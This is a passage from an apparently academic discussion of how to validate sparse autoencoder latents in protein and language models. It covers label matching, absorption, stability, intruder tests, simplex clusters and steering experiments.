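An outside measure can sometimes help decide between a clustering and an existing set of categories. In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2025) used 27,888 company descriptions from annual reports filed in the United States between 1996 and 2020. They summed each latent's activations over each description and clustered the companies within each year. They then judged both the clusters and SIC codes, the industry codes used by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, by how closely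 the monthly share returns of companies in the same group moved together, rather than treating the codes as the right answer.

The average correlation was 0.359 within SAE clusters, 0.231 within SIC codes, at most 0.219 within clusters of text embeddings, and 0.161 across all companies. However, Molinari and colleagues chose the cutoff for the SAE clusters by maximising this correlation on part of the data, whereas SIC codes have no such setting. In a stricter version, they chose each year's cutoff from the previous five years, and the correlation averaged 0.385 for 2001 to 2020. Overfitting is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap.

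Cluster size may still explain some of the clusters' advantage over industry codes. The score gives every cluster equal weight, so many small clusters of nearly identical companies could raise the score even if the larger clusters were no better than industry codes. Comparing groups of the same size would test this.

A trading test gave less support to the SAE clusters. Molinari and colleagues simulated a strategy that trades pairs of similar companies and measured its return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio). The strategy scored 12.18 with the original SAE clusters, 10.57 with the best clusters of text embeddings, 9.70 with SIC codes, and 9.69 with the stricter version of the SAE clusters. The SAE clusters probably contain information about shared price movements that industry codes lack, but it is much less clear that traders would profit from it.

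### Why a good candidate may fail to match

A low score can have several causes, and the particular inputs on which a latent and a category disagree help to distinguish them.

| Possible cause | Typical disagreement | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are incomplete | The latent fires on inputs outside the category | Whether another database lists those inputs as members |
| The latent is broader than the category | The latent fires on inputs outside the category | Whether those inputs belong to a related category |
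| The SAE splits the category among several latents | The latent misses many members | Whether other latents fire on the rest |
| A more specific latent absorbs some members | The latent misses particular kinds of member | Whether a latent with a similar direction fires on them |
| The class does not form a cluster | Clusters merge or divide classes | Whether a classifier can still tell the classes apart |

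Incomplete labels can lower the score of a latent that makes no mistakes. Suppose a latent fires on all 1,000 zinc-binding residues in a collection and on nothing else, but curators have recorded only 600 of them. The other 400 count as false alarms, so precision is 0.6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.75.

Simon and Zou found false positives that reflected missing annotations. One latent fires on a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. A second latent led them to a protein whose peptidase S1 domain was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in InterPro. They say that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but a few examples are not enough to establish how often. A stronger test would check a random sample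 of a latent's false positives against InterPro and compare the share confirmed with the share for similar proteins on which the latent does not fire. The earlier comparison of helix labels in Boltz-1 is better evidence of this kind because it covered all the false positives.

Lu and colleagues describe their label scores as lower bounds, because they also counted missing annotations as negatives. This is right if the gaps in the labels are unrelated to where the latent fires. But suppose the 600 recorded residues, out of 1,000 true ones, all come from well-studied protein families, and a latent fires on exactly those 600. Its measured F1 is 1, although its true recall is 0.6 and its true F1 is 0.75. Incomplete labels can therefore make a latent look better than it is if it fails to fire on the same proteins that curators missed.

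**Broader and narrower latents.** Simon and Zou describe three latents with similar decoder directions that all match the beta barrels (protein sheets rolled into tubes) of TonB-dependent receptors. One fires almost only on these barrels and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two also fire on beta barrels in other proteins, which lowers their F1 to 0.793 and 0.611. Both seem to represent a reasonable category, "beta barrel", and score lower only because they are tested against a narrower one.

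A latent can also be narrower than its category. In another group, three latents fire on different parts of the binding site in kinases. Researchers call it feature splitting when an SAE uses several latents for what people treat as one category. For example, if four latents each fire on a different quarter of a category and nowhere else, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. None would pass an F1 cutoff of 0.5, even though together they match the category exactly.

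Simon and Zou's domain-level recall solves only part of this problem. If the four latents fire on different parts of every domain, each has a recall of 1 because it fires somewhere in every domain. But if they fire on domains from four different subfamilies, each still has a recall of 0.25.

In absorption, a general latent for the category exists but does not fire on some members because a more specific latent covers them. This differs from feature splitting, where there may be no latent for the whole category. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* lists absorption among the weaknesses that have held SAEs back, and cites *A is for Absorption* by Chanin and colleagues (2024).

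The earlier example of the word "lion" shows how the sparsity penalty can cause absorption. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a direction for beginning with L, and $\mathbf{v}$ a direction for the other things that distinguish "lion". Suppose that both have length 1, that they are perpendicular, and that the model's activations for "lion" are $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$. An SAE could reconstruct this in two ways:

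$$\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v} = 1 \cdot \mathbf{u} + 1 \cdot \mathbf{v} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}, \quad \text{where } \mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect. In the first, two latents fire and the penalty is 2. In the second, only the "lion" latent fires, and the penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but its training similarly favours the second option because that option uses one of the $K$ active latents instead of two.

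Absorption can be hard to notice from a score. If specific latents fire in place of the general latent on 150 of 1,000 words that begin with L, the general latent can still have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92. But it misses particular words rather than random ones, and on each of those words a specific latent fires whose direction is similar to its own. In the example, $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Looking for such latents is a practical way to find absorption.

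Matryoshka SAEs might reduce both splitting and absorption. They arrange latents in nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. The smallest group has few latents, which encourages them to be broad. Parsan and colleagues compared Matryoshka and TopK SAEs and found that both matched 233 categories in the large ESM-2. In the small one, the Matryoshka SAE matched 72 and the TopK SAE matched 95. This comparison is only a weak test of splitting and absorption, because domain-level recall already hides many misses within a domain.

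A clustering may also disagree with the labels because the classes do not correspond to separate groups in the data. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (Zhang, Zhong and Yuan, 2019) gives a simple example of three well-separated groups of points, two of which belong to the same class. K-means with three clusters found the groups, but its ARI against the class labels was only 0.50. With two clusters, it merged the two groups of the same class and scored a perfect 1.00. Choosing the number of clusters by agreement with the labels would have missed a real division in the data.

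The opposite can happen when classes overlap. Zhang and colleagues used the heights and weights of 400 men and women, which form a single cloud of points. Treating everyone as one cluster gives an ARI of 0, while splitting the cloud in two with k-means gives 0.57. Height and weight carry information about sex, but there is no gap between the sexes for a clustering algorithm to find. Both problems can occur together. In one set of wrist-sensor readings, walking downstairs produced two dense regions, one of which overlapped with readings from walking upstairs.

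A low ARI is weak evidence that the activations lack information about a class, because a classifier, or even a single latent, might separate classes that a clustering merges.

### Why a match may mislead

Simon and Zou found that some latents match individual amino acids even when ESM-2's weights are shuffled, so these matches don't require the model to have learned anything. Latents that depend on learning can also match a category by responding to something that occurs with it, not to the category itself.

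A latent that matches a labelled category may instead detect something correlated with it, which in proteins is often family membership. Suppose a latent fires on one conserved active-site position in a family of enzymes. It will have high precision for the category "active site", but it may just detect the family. This is a serious concern because many of RumiFold's labelled latents detect families. Testing the latent on other families with the same kind of active site would help to show which it detects. If it never fires there, "active site of this family" is a better description.

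Text latents can have the same problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compared answers that one language model had written in different tones. For the "organized" tone, one of the top latents had the description "Q/A transition points in educational content". The latent distinguishes the organised answers, probably because they are laid out like teaching material, so it might not fire on a well-organised letter.

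A match is also weaker evidence if researchers used the labels to choose the SAE. For each layer of ESM-2, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose latents best matched Swiss-Prot categories. They calculated the reported scores on proteins that they hadn't used to choose the SAE, but a typical SAE would probably still match fewer than the 143 categories they reported. They chose SAEs for the shuffled model in the same way, though from only six settings per layer. Having fewer settings to choose from is too small a difference to explain why the shuffled model's SAEs matched none of the complex categories.

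Labels can also enter through the model that the SAE is trained on. Most of RumiFold's gain over ESM-C in latents for functional sites was present before Gene Ontology training, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the gain came from learning to fold proteins. But RumiFold's main training had already included a stage in which it learned to name a protein's functional residues. If the SAE was trained on the model after that stage, as appears to be the case, the extra latents might owe more to the labels used in that stage than to folding. Lu and colleagues also have a version of RumiFold trained only to fold, and training an SAE on it would help to settle the question.

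The most direct way to use labels is to include them in the SAE's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}(R + \lambda S + \mu C)$$

Here $C$ measures how badly certain latents predict their assigned labels, and $\mu$ sets its weight. A latent trained in this way may be useful, for example to detect zinc-binding sites in new proteins. But a match with its assigned category shows only that the training worked, not that the model's activations naturally divide along those lines, since the researcher supplied the division. As Peng and colleagues explain, researchers also specify the concepts in concept bottleneck models before training, whereas an ordinary SAE learns its own. To test whether an SAE trained with labels can discover features, a researcher would need categories that were not used in training.

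### What can be done with a candidate that matches nothing?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. They start from two large evaluations in which SAEs did badly. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using SAE latents did no better than ones using the model's activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods beat SAEs both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output towards them.

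In all these tasks, someone had already named the concept. Peng and colleagues give good reasons to expect other methods to outperform SAEs there. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, and language models are trained to follow instructions, so asking for a concept in a prompt works well. But neither a classifier nor a prompt produces a list of concepts that the researcher hadn't thought of.

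Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer beforehand. The concept need not be new to science, and labels may still be able to confirm it. For instance, researchers are familiar with surprise but might not know that it predicts clicks on headlines. Once an SAE has suggested this, they can test the prediction without the SAE by labelling the headlines for surprise, as in HypotheSAEs. An unreliable latent does less harm here than it would in a classifier, because the later test can catch the mistake.

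A candidate that matches no labelled category may instead be an artefact of the SAE or the data. A convincing description does not rule this out, because latents from untrained language models can also receive good descriptions.

I think the two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Marking which headlines are surprising directly tests the claim that surprising headlines get more clicks, and the quality of the latent hardly matters for that claim. It doesn't settle whether a model represents surprise, because the concept may be real even if the model doesn't use it. Peng and colleagues' own example from language models fits this distinction. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before a model wrote a line of verse ending in that word, and they intervened on the model to confirm that it was planning the rhyme.

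Later tests also catch only false candidates, so nothing in the procedure will reveal that the SAE lacks a latent for an important concept.

Other records can help explain latents that match no labelled category. Simon and Zou found a cluster of latents that matched no Swiss-Prot category. The proteins that activated them were mostly glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. For most of these proteins, Swiss-Prot described the function in text but had no labels on the binding-site residues. One protein did have such labels, next to the residues on which a latent fired. Simon and Zou used those labels to suggest where the binding sites lie in the other proteins.

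This is good evidence that the cluster represents a known type of enzyme and that it failed to match because the labels were in the wrong form. The proposed binding sites are less certain, and Simon and Zou say the sites need further validation. The language model that described one of these latents had received information from Swiss-Prot, so its description is not independent confirmation.

A researcher can record what a candidate predicts and compare it with annotations that appear later. Lu and colleagues did something similar with RumiFold's attention, which shows how much the model draws on each residue when it makes a prediction. The function of the human protein TMEM68 was unknown until 2023, when experiments showed that the protein makes a type of fat and stops working if one histidine is changed. Lu and colleagues left TMEM68 and its relatives out of the training on functions and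 residues. When RumiFold identified the protein's function, it gave that histidine 11 per cent of its attention, more than it gave any of the other 323 residues.

They point out that a biologist could have guessed the same residue by comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes, and that they selected this case. A fairer test would record predictions for many latents in advance and count how many later annotations agree.

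**Testing a prediction about behaviour.** *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* looked for latents that occurred together in the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred with latents for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It sometimes used the phrase even for coding problems, whereas a similar model without this training never did.

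Nobody had a labelled category for this pattern, but the evidence is strong because anyone can search for the phrase and the prediction could have failed on the new prompts. Tulu 3's documentation also shows that its developers asked for the phrase when they generated the training data.

**Another unsupervised method can provide a comparison.** Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens without using an SAE. They made small random changes to the weights of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and measured how the model's error on a token varied with changes in each attention head. Tokens with similar patterns across the heads formed 510 clusters. One contained opening brackets in functions such as "f(x)", and another contained those in lists of options such as "(a)".

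Gordon and colleagues compared these clusters with latents from SAEs on Pythia-70M. A latent matched a cluster if it fired unusually strongly on the cluster's tokens and weakly on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this rate, partly because each token belongs to only one cluster, whereas several latents usually fire on it. A cluster without a match is therefore not necessarily spurious.

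Some matches may also be less impressive than they look. Many clusters contain a single token in a particular context, such as 2 as an exponent. A latent that fires on every 2 could match this cluster without detecting exponents. Checking whether the latent also fires on other uses of 2 would show whether it agrees with the cluster. The two models also learned from the same collection of texts, so both methods could pick up the same quirk of the data.

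Agreement between the methods still makes a candidate less likely to be an artefact of SAE training, since Gordon and colleagues' method uses neither a sparsity penalty nor reconstruction. They also found that in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same cluster remained closer to one another than tokens in random groups, so the clusters are not specific to one small model.

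## Do the checks agree on the same candidates?

Researchers often use one check to decide which candidates to put through another. For example, they may discard unstable latents before paying for a language model to judge the rest. This works only if most of the discarded latents would have failed the second check too. Three studies from 2026 put the same candidates through several checks, and the results often conflict.

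### Stability and coherence in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 latents that fire fairly rarely from an SAE on one layer of Boltz-1, and 141 were suitable for testing. They scored each latent's stability as its average decoder similarity to its matches in SAEs trained with two other seeds, and ran an intruder test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Seventeen latents had a stability of at least 0.5, and 17 passed the intruder test, but only nine did both.

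| | Passed the intruder test | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Stability below 0.5 | 8 | 116 | 124 |
| Total | 17 | 124 | 141 |

The two checks agreed on 125 of the 141 latents. Most of that agreement could arise by chance, because most latents failed both checks, and two unrelated checks with the same pass rates would agree on about 111. The results are still clearly associated, with 53 per cent of the stable latents passing the intruder test, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

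Testing only the stable latents takes 1.9 evaluations per passing latent, compared with 8.3 for the whole sample, but it misses eight of the 17 passing latents. It may not save money, because judging all 141 latents cost $28.76, and Jedryszek and Crook expect that training two extra SAEs would cost more. Needing fewer evaluations would matter to someone who already had the other SAEs or wanted to judge many thousands of latents.

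The choice of sample also favours stability. In an earlier comparison, Jedryszek and Crook matched the most and least stable latents on how often they fire and found no difference in their intruder scores. They then moved to rarer latents, partly because stability had predicted matches with labelled categories among them. They acknowledge that they chose this range knowing where stability helps, so the association may be weaker among other latents.

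### Why stability seems to predict matches with labels

Jedryszek and Crook also compared stability with F1 for 35 labelled categories (the 20 amino acids and 15 structural or functional categories). At each of 21 layers, they found the latent with the highest F1 for each category, which gave 735 latents. The correlation between stability and F1 was 0.51 across all 735, but only 0.09 to 0.19 within a single type of category.

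The difference arises because some types of category score high on both measures. The last column of the next table uses Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent.

| Type of category | Mean F1 of the best latents | Share of latents found in both other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | 0.84 | 56% |
| Secondary structure, such as helices | 0.67 | 16% |
| Swiss-Prot functional annotations | 0.21 | 15% |

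Latents for amino acids are mostly accurate and often stable, while those for functional annotations are mostly inaccurate and rarely stable. Pooling the two types produces a correlation between stability and accuracy even if the two are unrelated within each type. For example, suppose two equally large groups show no correlation within either group, but one group's mean is two within-group standard deviations higher on both measures. The pooled correlation is then 0.5.

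The overall figure therefore mostly shows that amino-acid latents differ from functional ones. It is of little help in choosing the best of several zinc latents.

A second analysis left out the amino-acid categories and scored every latent against the other 15. Among latents that fire fairly rarely, requiring a stability of at least 0.5 nearly doubled the share that matched a category. Amino-acid latents may still explain this increase, although it looks like better evidence for stability. The 15 categories include disulfide bonds, which involve only cysteines, and phosphoserines, which are modified serines. A latent counted as a match if its F1 was just 0.05 above the score with shuffled labels, so a latent that fires on cysteines in general might count as a match for disulfide bonds. Scoring that category only among cysteines would show whether this happened.

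### What the judge was responding to

Amino acids also explain much of the agreement between stability and the intruder test. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picks, from the five examples, the one whose highlighted residues have the most unusual mix of amino acids. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3 per cent of the time and the language model 34.3 per cent. Sixteen of the 17 latents that passed with the language model also passed with the rule.

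The judge could also have used the surrounding sequence, but there is no evidence that it did. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other examples. The judge was right in 15 per cent of these trials, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Its instructions were to consider amino-acid identity first, which probably made this worse.

So the two checks agree partly because both favour latents for particular amino acids. Latent 796, which fires only on cysteine, passes both.

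This led Jedryszek and Crook to try a simpler filter they call residue precision, which is a latent's precision for the amino acid on which it fires most often. The next table compares the filters and shows how many of the five passing latents with functional-site descriptions each one keeps. Three of the five descriptions are about zinc, one is about the HRD motif, and one is about binding or active sites.

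| Latents judged | Number judged | Number that pass | Functional-site latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 5 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Residue precision finds more passing latents than stability and needs only one SAE. However, Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after seeing that it was related to the judge's accuracy on these same latents, so it needs testing on new ones. It may also work well only because this judge relies so heavily on amino acids.

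The design of an intruder test can affect scores more than the latents do. At first, the judge's answers were cut off at 16 tokens, and it scored 17 per cent on 20 latents that clearly detect amino acids. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97 per cent. Without those 20 known cases, the low scores would have looked like evidence that the latents had no pattern.

The highlighting can also reveal which example is the intruder. Genuine examples are centred on a residue where the latent fires strongly. If the intruder has the right number of highlights but in random positions, choosing the example with an unhighlighted centre identifies it 80 per cent of the time. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this by copying the highlights from a genuine example onto the intruder, which reduced the success rate of a rule based on positions alone to 20 per cent.

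### Which descriptions held up

The same language model described each latent in a separate request. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context, such as "cysteine" and "in a zinc-binding site". Before calculating any scores, they decided by hand which labelled category each claim referred to. They then measured whether the context was enriched among residues of the named kind, and accepted the claim if the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above 1.

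All 17 amino-acid claims passed, as expected, since the language model had seen the highlighted residues. Sixteen descriptions also made a claim about context, and 11 of those claims passed. The standard for passing is low, so a latent described as firing on glycine in loops passed with an enrichment of 1.13, while the HRD latent passed with 114. Two of the five failures are uncertain because they rest on only four and seven residues in the claimed context.

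The language model had also been given Swiss-Prot annotations for some of its examples. Excluding the proteins in its examples from the test did not change any verdict. A stricter version excluded every protein that could have supplied an example, which left two latents with too little data to test and caused a third to fail.

Grouping the 17 latents by stability shows how far this check disagrees with the first one.

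| Result of the context claim | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4 | 7 |
| Failed | 4 | 1 |
| No context named | 1 | 0 |

Among these latents, the unstable ones more often had an accurate description of context. With only eight testable latents in each group, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.28 by Fisher's exact test), and the two failures based on very little data are both in the stable group. Still, these results show no sign that stable latents have more reliable descriptions.

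Jedryszek and Crook suggest why the two checks favour different latents. They divide the 17 latents into seven that respond, at least weakly, to many occurrences of an amino acid, and ten that respond to it only in particular contexts. The stability cutoff kept six of the seven latents in the first group and three of the ten in the second. Context claims passed for two of the six testable latents in the first group and nine of the ten in the second. A latent that fires on nearly every proline can hardly be enriched for any context among prolines, even if it is stable.

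All four zinc latents and the HRD latent fell below the cutoff, as did most latents of the second kind. The one functional-site latent above the cutoff fires on lysines and arginines at binding or active sites. It was a borderline case, because a slightly different method of matching latents would have put it just below 0.5.

One possible explanation is that other SAEs represent the same sites with a rotated set of latents. Jedryszek and Crook tested this by finding up to eight latents that fire along with each zinc or HRD latent, and comparing the subspaces these groups span in different SAEs. The overlap averaged 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid latents in the same test. This counts against rotation, although the test covered only five latents and one way of grouping them.

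For 18 amino acids, the SAE at the same layer had more than one latent that fired mainly on that amino acid. In every case, the latent that covered the most occurrences was stable, but only 29 of the other 78 were. This suggests a different explanation, that the SAEs learn the same broad latent for each amino acid but divide up the special cases differently. Simon and Zou found similar broad latents even in a protein model with shuffled weights, so the most stable latents may be the ones that depend least on what the model learned.

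These results come from one layer of one model, with one judge and no human comparison. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids as the genuine examples, which would force a judge to use context. They also advise against discarding latents just because they are unstable. Their results support this advice well, because discarding unstable latents would have removed most of those with a verified biological context.

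### Clusters that might represent uncertainty

Levinson tested a more complicated kind of candidate. The idea is that a cluster of latents might together represent how likely a model thinks each of several possibilities is. With three possibilities, the cluster's contribution to the activations would be

$$\mathbf{x} = p_1\mathbf{v}_1 + p_2\mathbf{v}_2 + p_3\mathbf{v}_3, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1$$

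where none of the $p_i$ is negative. All such points lie in a triangle with corners $\mathbf{v}_1$, $\mathbf{v}_2$ and $\mathbf{v}_3$. A corner represents certainty about one possibility, and the centre represents an even split among the three. The numbers $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are called barycentric coordinates. The general name for the shape is a simplex, and with four possibilities it is a pyramid with four corners.

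Earlier work had found such shapes in small models trained on artificial sequences. Levinson first tried the method on a similar toy model. Five independent hidden processes each produced a symbol at every step, and each of the 432 possible combinations was a token. A small language model learned to predict these tokens with 7.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing.

Levinson trained SAEs on this model and clustered their decoder directions. Five of the six clusters each corresponded to a different hidden process. When these five were used to predict the state of their process on held-out data, $R^2$ (the share of variation predicted) averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

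This shows that the method can recover a known structure even when every token mixes information from five sources. But the result comes from the best of many settings, and Levinson could identify that setting only because the true states were known. Researchers studying an ordinary language model don't know the true states, so they can't choose the best setting this way.

For Gemma 2, Levinson fitted simplexes with two to seven corners to the contribution of each k-subspace cluster. A cluster became a candidate if the fit improved clearly up to three or more corners and little after that. This gave 13 candidates with 4 to 26 latents each.

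Levinson also made null clusters by dividing the latents at random into groups with the same size distribution as the real clusters. Three of these, with 51, 47 and 17 latents, passed the same geometric screening. The two largest were much larger than any real candidate.

The gap between 13 and 3 suggests that the real clusters have more structure than random groups. However, the clustering algorithm grouped latents whose directions lay close to a small subspace, so their combined contribution is likely to have a simple shape whether or not it represents uncertainty. Random groups were not selected this way, which makes them a weak null.

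### Testing whether the coordinates add anything

A triangle can also appear when a cluster represents three separate things and never a mixture. Suppose one latent fires on first-person text, another on second-person text and a third on third-person text. The activations would have three corners, but the first-person latent alone could predict words like "my". Levinson's main test checks whether the barycentric coordinates predict the model's output better than the best single latent.

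1. Collect positions in ordinary text where the cluster's contribution is near a corner, and others where it is in the interior of the simplex.
2. Choose the 50 tokens whose predicted probability varies most near the corners.
3. For each token, fit a linear model that predicts its log-probability from the coordinates, and another from each latent alone.
4. On held-out positions, compare the $R^2$ of the coordinates with that of the best single latent for that token.
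5. Use a signed-rank test to decide whether the coordinates do better across the 50 tokens.

The next table gives the share of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates did better. Bold marks a significant advantage.

| Cluster | Latents | Near corners | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | **100%** | **100%** |
| 512_229 | 22 | **100%** | **58%** |
| 768_596 | 6 | **98%** | 16% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | **100%** |
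| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | **84%** |
| Eight other real clusters | 4 to 26 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 16% |
| Null | 51 | 0% | 0% |
| Null | 47 | 6% | 0% |
| Null | 17 | 22% | 0% |

Five real clusters passed on at least one of the two sets of positions, and no null cluster passed on either. Levinson calls this contrast the central result. According to one caption in the paper, a null cluster passed in the interior, but the results under it and the main text contradict this.

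The fact that no null passed is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only three nulls. If five passes fell at random among the 16 clusters, there would be about a 29 per cent chance that none of them was a null. The very small p-values for individual clusters, some below $10^{-15}$, do not make up for having so few nulls. They are also calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, although the predictions for all 50 come from the same few hundred positions.

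The size of the nulls is another problem. A cluster of 51 latents offers more chances to find a good single latent, so its coordinates are less likely to beat the best one. The real clusters show no sign of this effect, though, since the five that passed have 17 latents on average and the other eight have 14. Testing more nulls, matched in size to the real clusters, would show whether size matters and would take little extra work.

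I think the choice of baseline matters more. Three coordinates that sum to 1 contain two independent numbers, while a single latent provides only one. Two unrelated latents together could therefore outperform either one alone without representing any mixture. Levinson raises a similar possibility for cluster 512_181, whose 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions. Comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be a fairer test of whether the simplex itself adds anything.

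### Two checks that the nulls also passed

Levinson measured how much the model's next-token predictions differ between positions near different corners, and divided this by the difference between positions near the same corner. A ratio above 1 means the corners correspond to different predictions. All 13 real clusters had ratios above 1, but this doesn't distinguish them from the three nulls, which had ratios of 1.11 to 1.33. Eight of the real clusters scored below all three nulls.

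For the steering test, one language model wrote a label for each corner, and another tried to recognise the corner's texts from that label. In eight real clusters, the second model could recognise at least two corners well enough for the test. For these clusters, Levinson pushed the activations from one corner towards another and measured how often the resulting text matched the target corner's label. The scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419 for real clusters and from 0.150 to 0.358 for nulls.

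Only cluster 768_596 scored higher than every null cluster. With eight real clusters and three nulls, a real one would get the top score 73 per cent of the time even if both groups steered equally well. Each score is also the highest from several kinds and strengths of push, which raises the scores of both groups.

Levinson highlights 768_596 because it is the only cluster that passed the prediction test and also steered well. Its three corners seem to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text, but the evidence for a mixture is poor. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, its coordinates had an $R^2$ of about zero, compared with 0.09 for the best single latent. The language model could hardly recognise the second-person corner. The separate descriptions of the cluster's latents do not fit the labels either. The latent that accounts for 97 per cent of the cluster's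 activity at the first-person corner is described as being about non-profit organisations and charitable donations.

The checks disagree even more on the other clusters. Only one of the five that passed the prediction test had corners recognisable enough for steering. The other seven clusters with recognisable enough corners failed the prediction test. Cluster 512_17, which had the most consistent labels, failed the prediction test and had the lowest steering score.

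So a researcher who selected clusters by how easy they were to label would have kept almost none of those that passed the main test. Levinson calls the work preliminary and says that confirming the results would require texts in which the position on the simplex is known. That seems right, because the results identify a few clusters worth studying further but do not establish that any represents the model's uncertainty.

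### A label that does not predict what a latent does

Even if labels, coherence and stability all agreed, the latent's effect on the model could still be different. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The texts that most activate one latent often contain phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so the researchers labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then added a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations:

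$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

A positive coefficient $c$ strengthens the latent's direction and a negative one suppresses it. If the label described the latent's effect, positive values should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted disclaimers in 96 answers for each coefficient. They also counted how many answers were intact, meaning they had a varied vocabulary and repeated no five-word phrase.

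| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3% | 29% |
| −500 | 73% | 90% |
| 0 | 88% | 93% |
| +500 | 34% | 13% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Strengthening the latent reduced disclaimers, so the prediction based on its label was wrong. At a strength of +500, the model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only one answer in eight was intact at that strength, so damage to the text may explain part of the change.

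A similar latent in Gemma 2 gives cleaner evidence. At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 per cent, and the share written mainly as "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of these answers were intact. The researchers describe this as a switch from one style to another, but at least 61 per cent of the answers must have had both a disclaimer and the "we" style. Suppressing the latent reduces disclaimers, as its label predicts, but the label doesn't predict the shift to "we".

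The Qwen latent may also have been poorly labelled. The researchers gave two language models four of the texts that activated it most strongly, without the original label. Both models described the latent as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That description would have predicted the contemplative answers quite well. So the example shows the danger of relying on one description, as well as of inferring a latent's effect from the texts that activate it.

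Even an accurate match with a labelled category can reveal little about how a latent affects the model's output. F1 measures how well the latent's firing matches the category, and that firing depends on its encoder. The latent's effect depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a latent as a pair of directions, one for reading and one for writing. In Llama 3.1, they found many early latents that were closely tied to particular input tokens but did not directly promote particular output tokens. In late layers, they found the reverse.

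Some latents mainly affect attention, which controls how information moves between tokens. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to predict which latents would strongly affect where a token directs its attention, then tested the predictions by removing each latent. Removing a predicted latent typically had 43 to more than 2,000 times the effect of removing a control latent. Such a latent could have an important role even if no description of the texts that activate it made sense.

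### Why steering needs nulls

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change its output, so an effect means little without a comparison. Liu and Deng paired each latent with a control that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. In another experiment, they selected latents whose decoder directions promoted a coherent group of tokens. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing the latent changed the score of its main token more than removing the control did. This is good evidence that the weights predict a real effect. It does not show that the effect matches a description of the texts that activate the latent, because Liu and Deng chose the token from the weights.

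Comparisons can also go wrong when researchers push along several latents together. In the steering-grid study, the researchers combined the disclaimer latent with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. The length of three combined unit directions depends on the cosine similarities $s_{ij}$ between them:

$$\|\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2 + \mathbf{u}_3\| = \sqrt{3 + 2(s_{12} + s_{13} + s_{23})}$$

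Here the pairwise similarities are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the sum of the three unit vectors has a length of about 1.91. A coefficient of 500 on all three therefore gives nearly as large a push as a coefficient of 1,000 on one.

Much of the apparent benefit of combining latents comes from pushing harder. At +500, the combined push put philosophical words into 89 per cent of answers about soup recipes, car engines and flat tyres. The philosophy latent alone did so in none of them at +500, but in 56 per cent at +1,000.

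Suppressing the three latents together produced some recipes that kept their layout but had invented codes in place of ingredients. To test whether any change of this size would do the same, the researchers tried random directions and five other groups of three latents. They counted answers with invented codes separately from answers that were extremely short or kept repeating a word or character.

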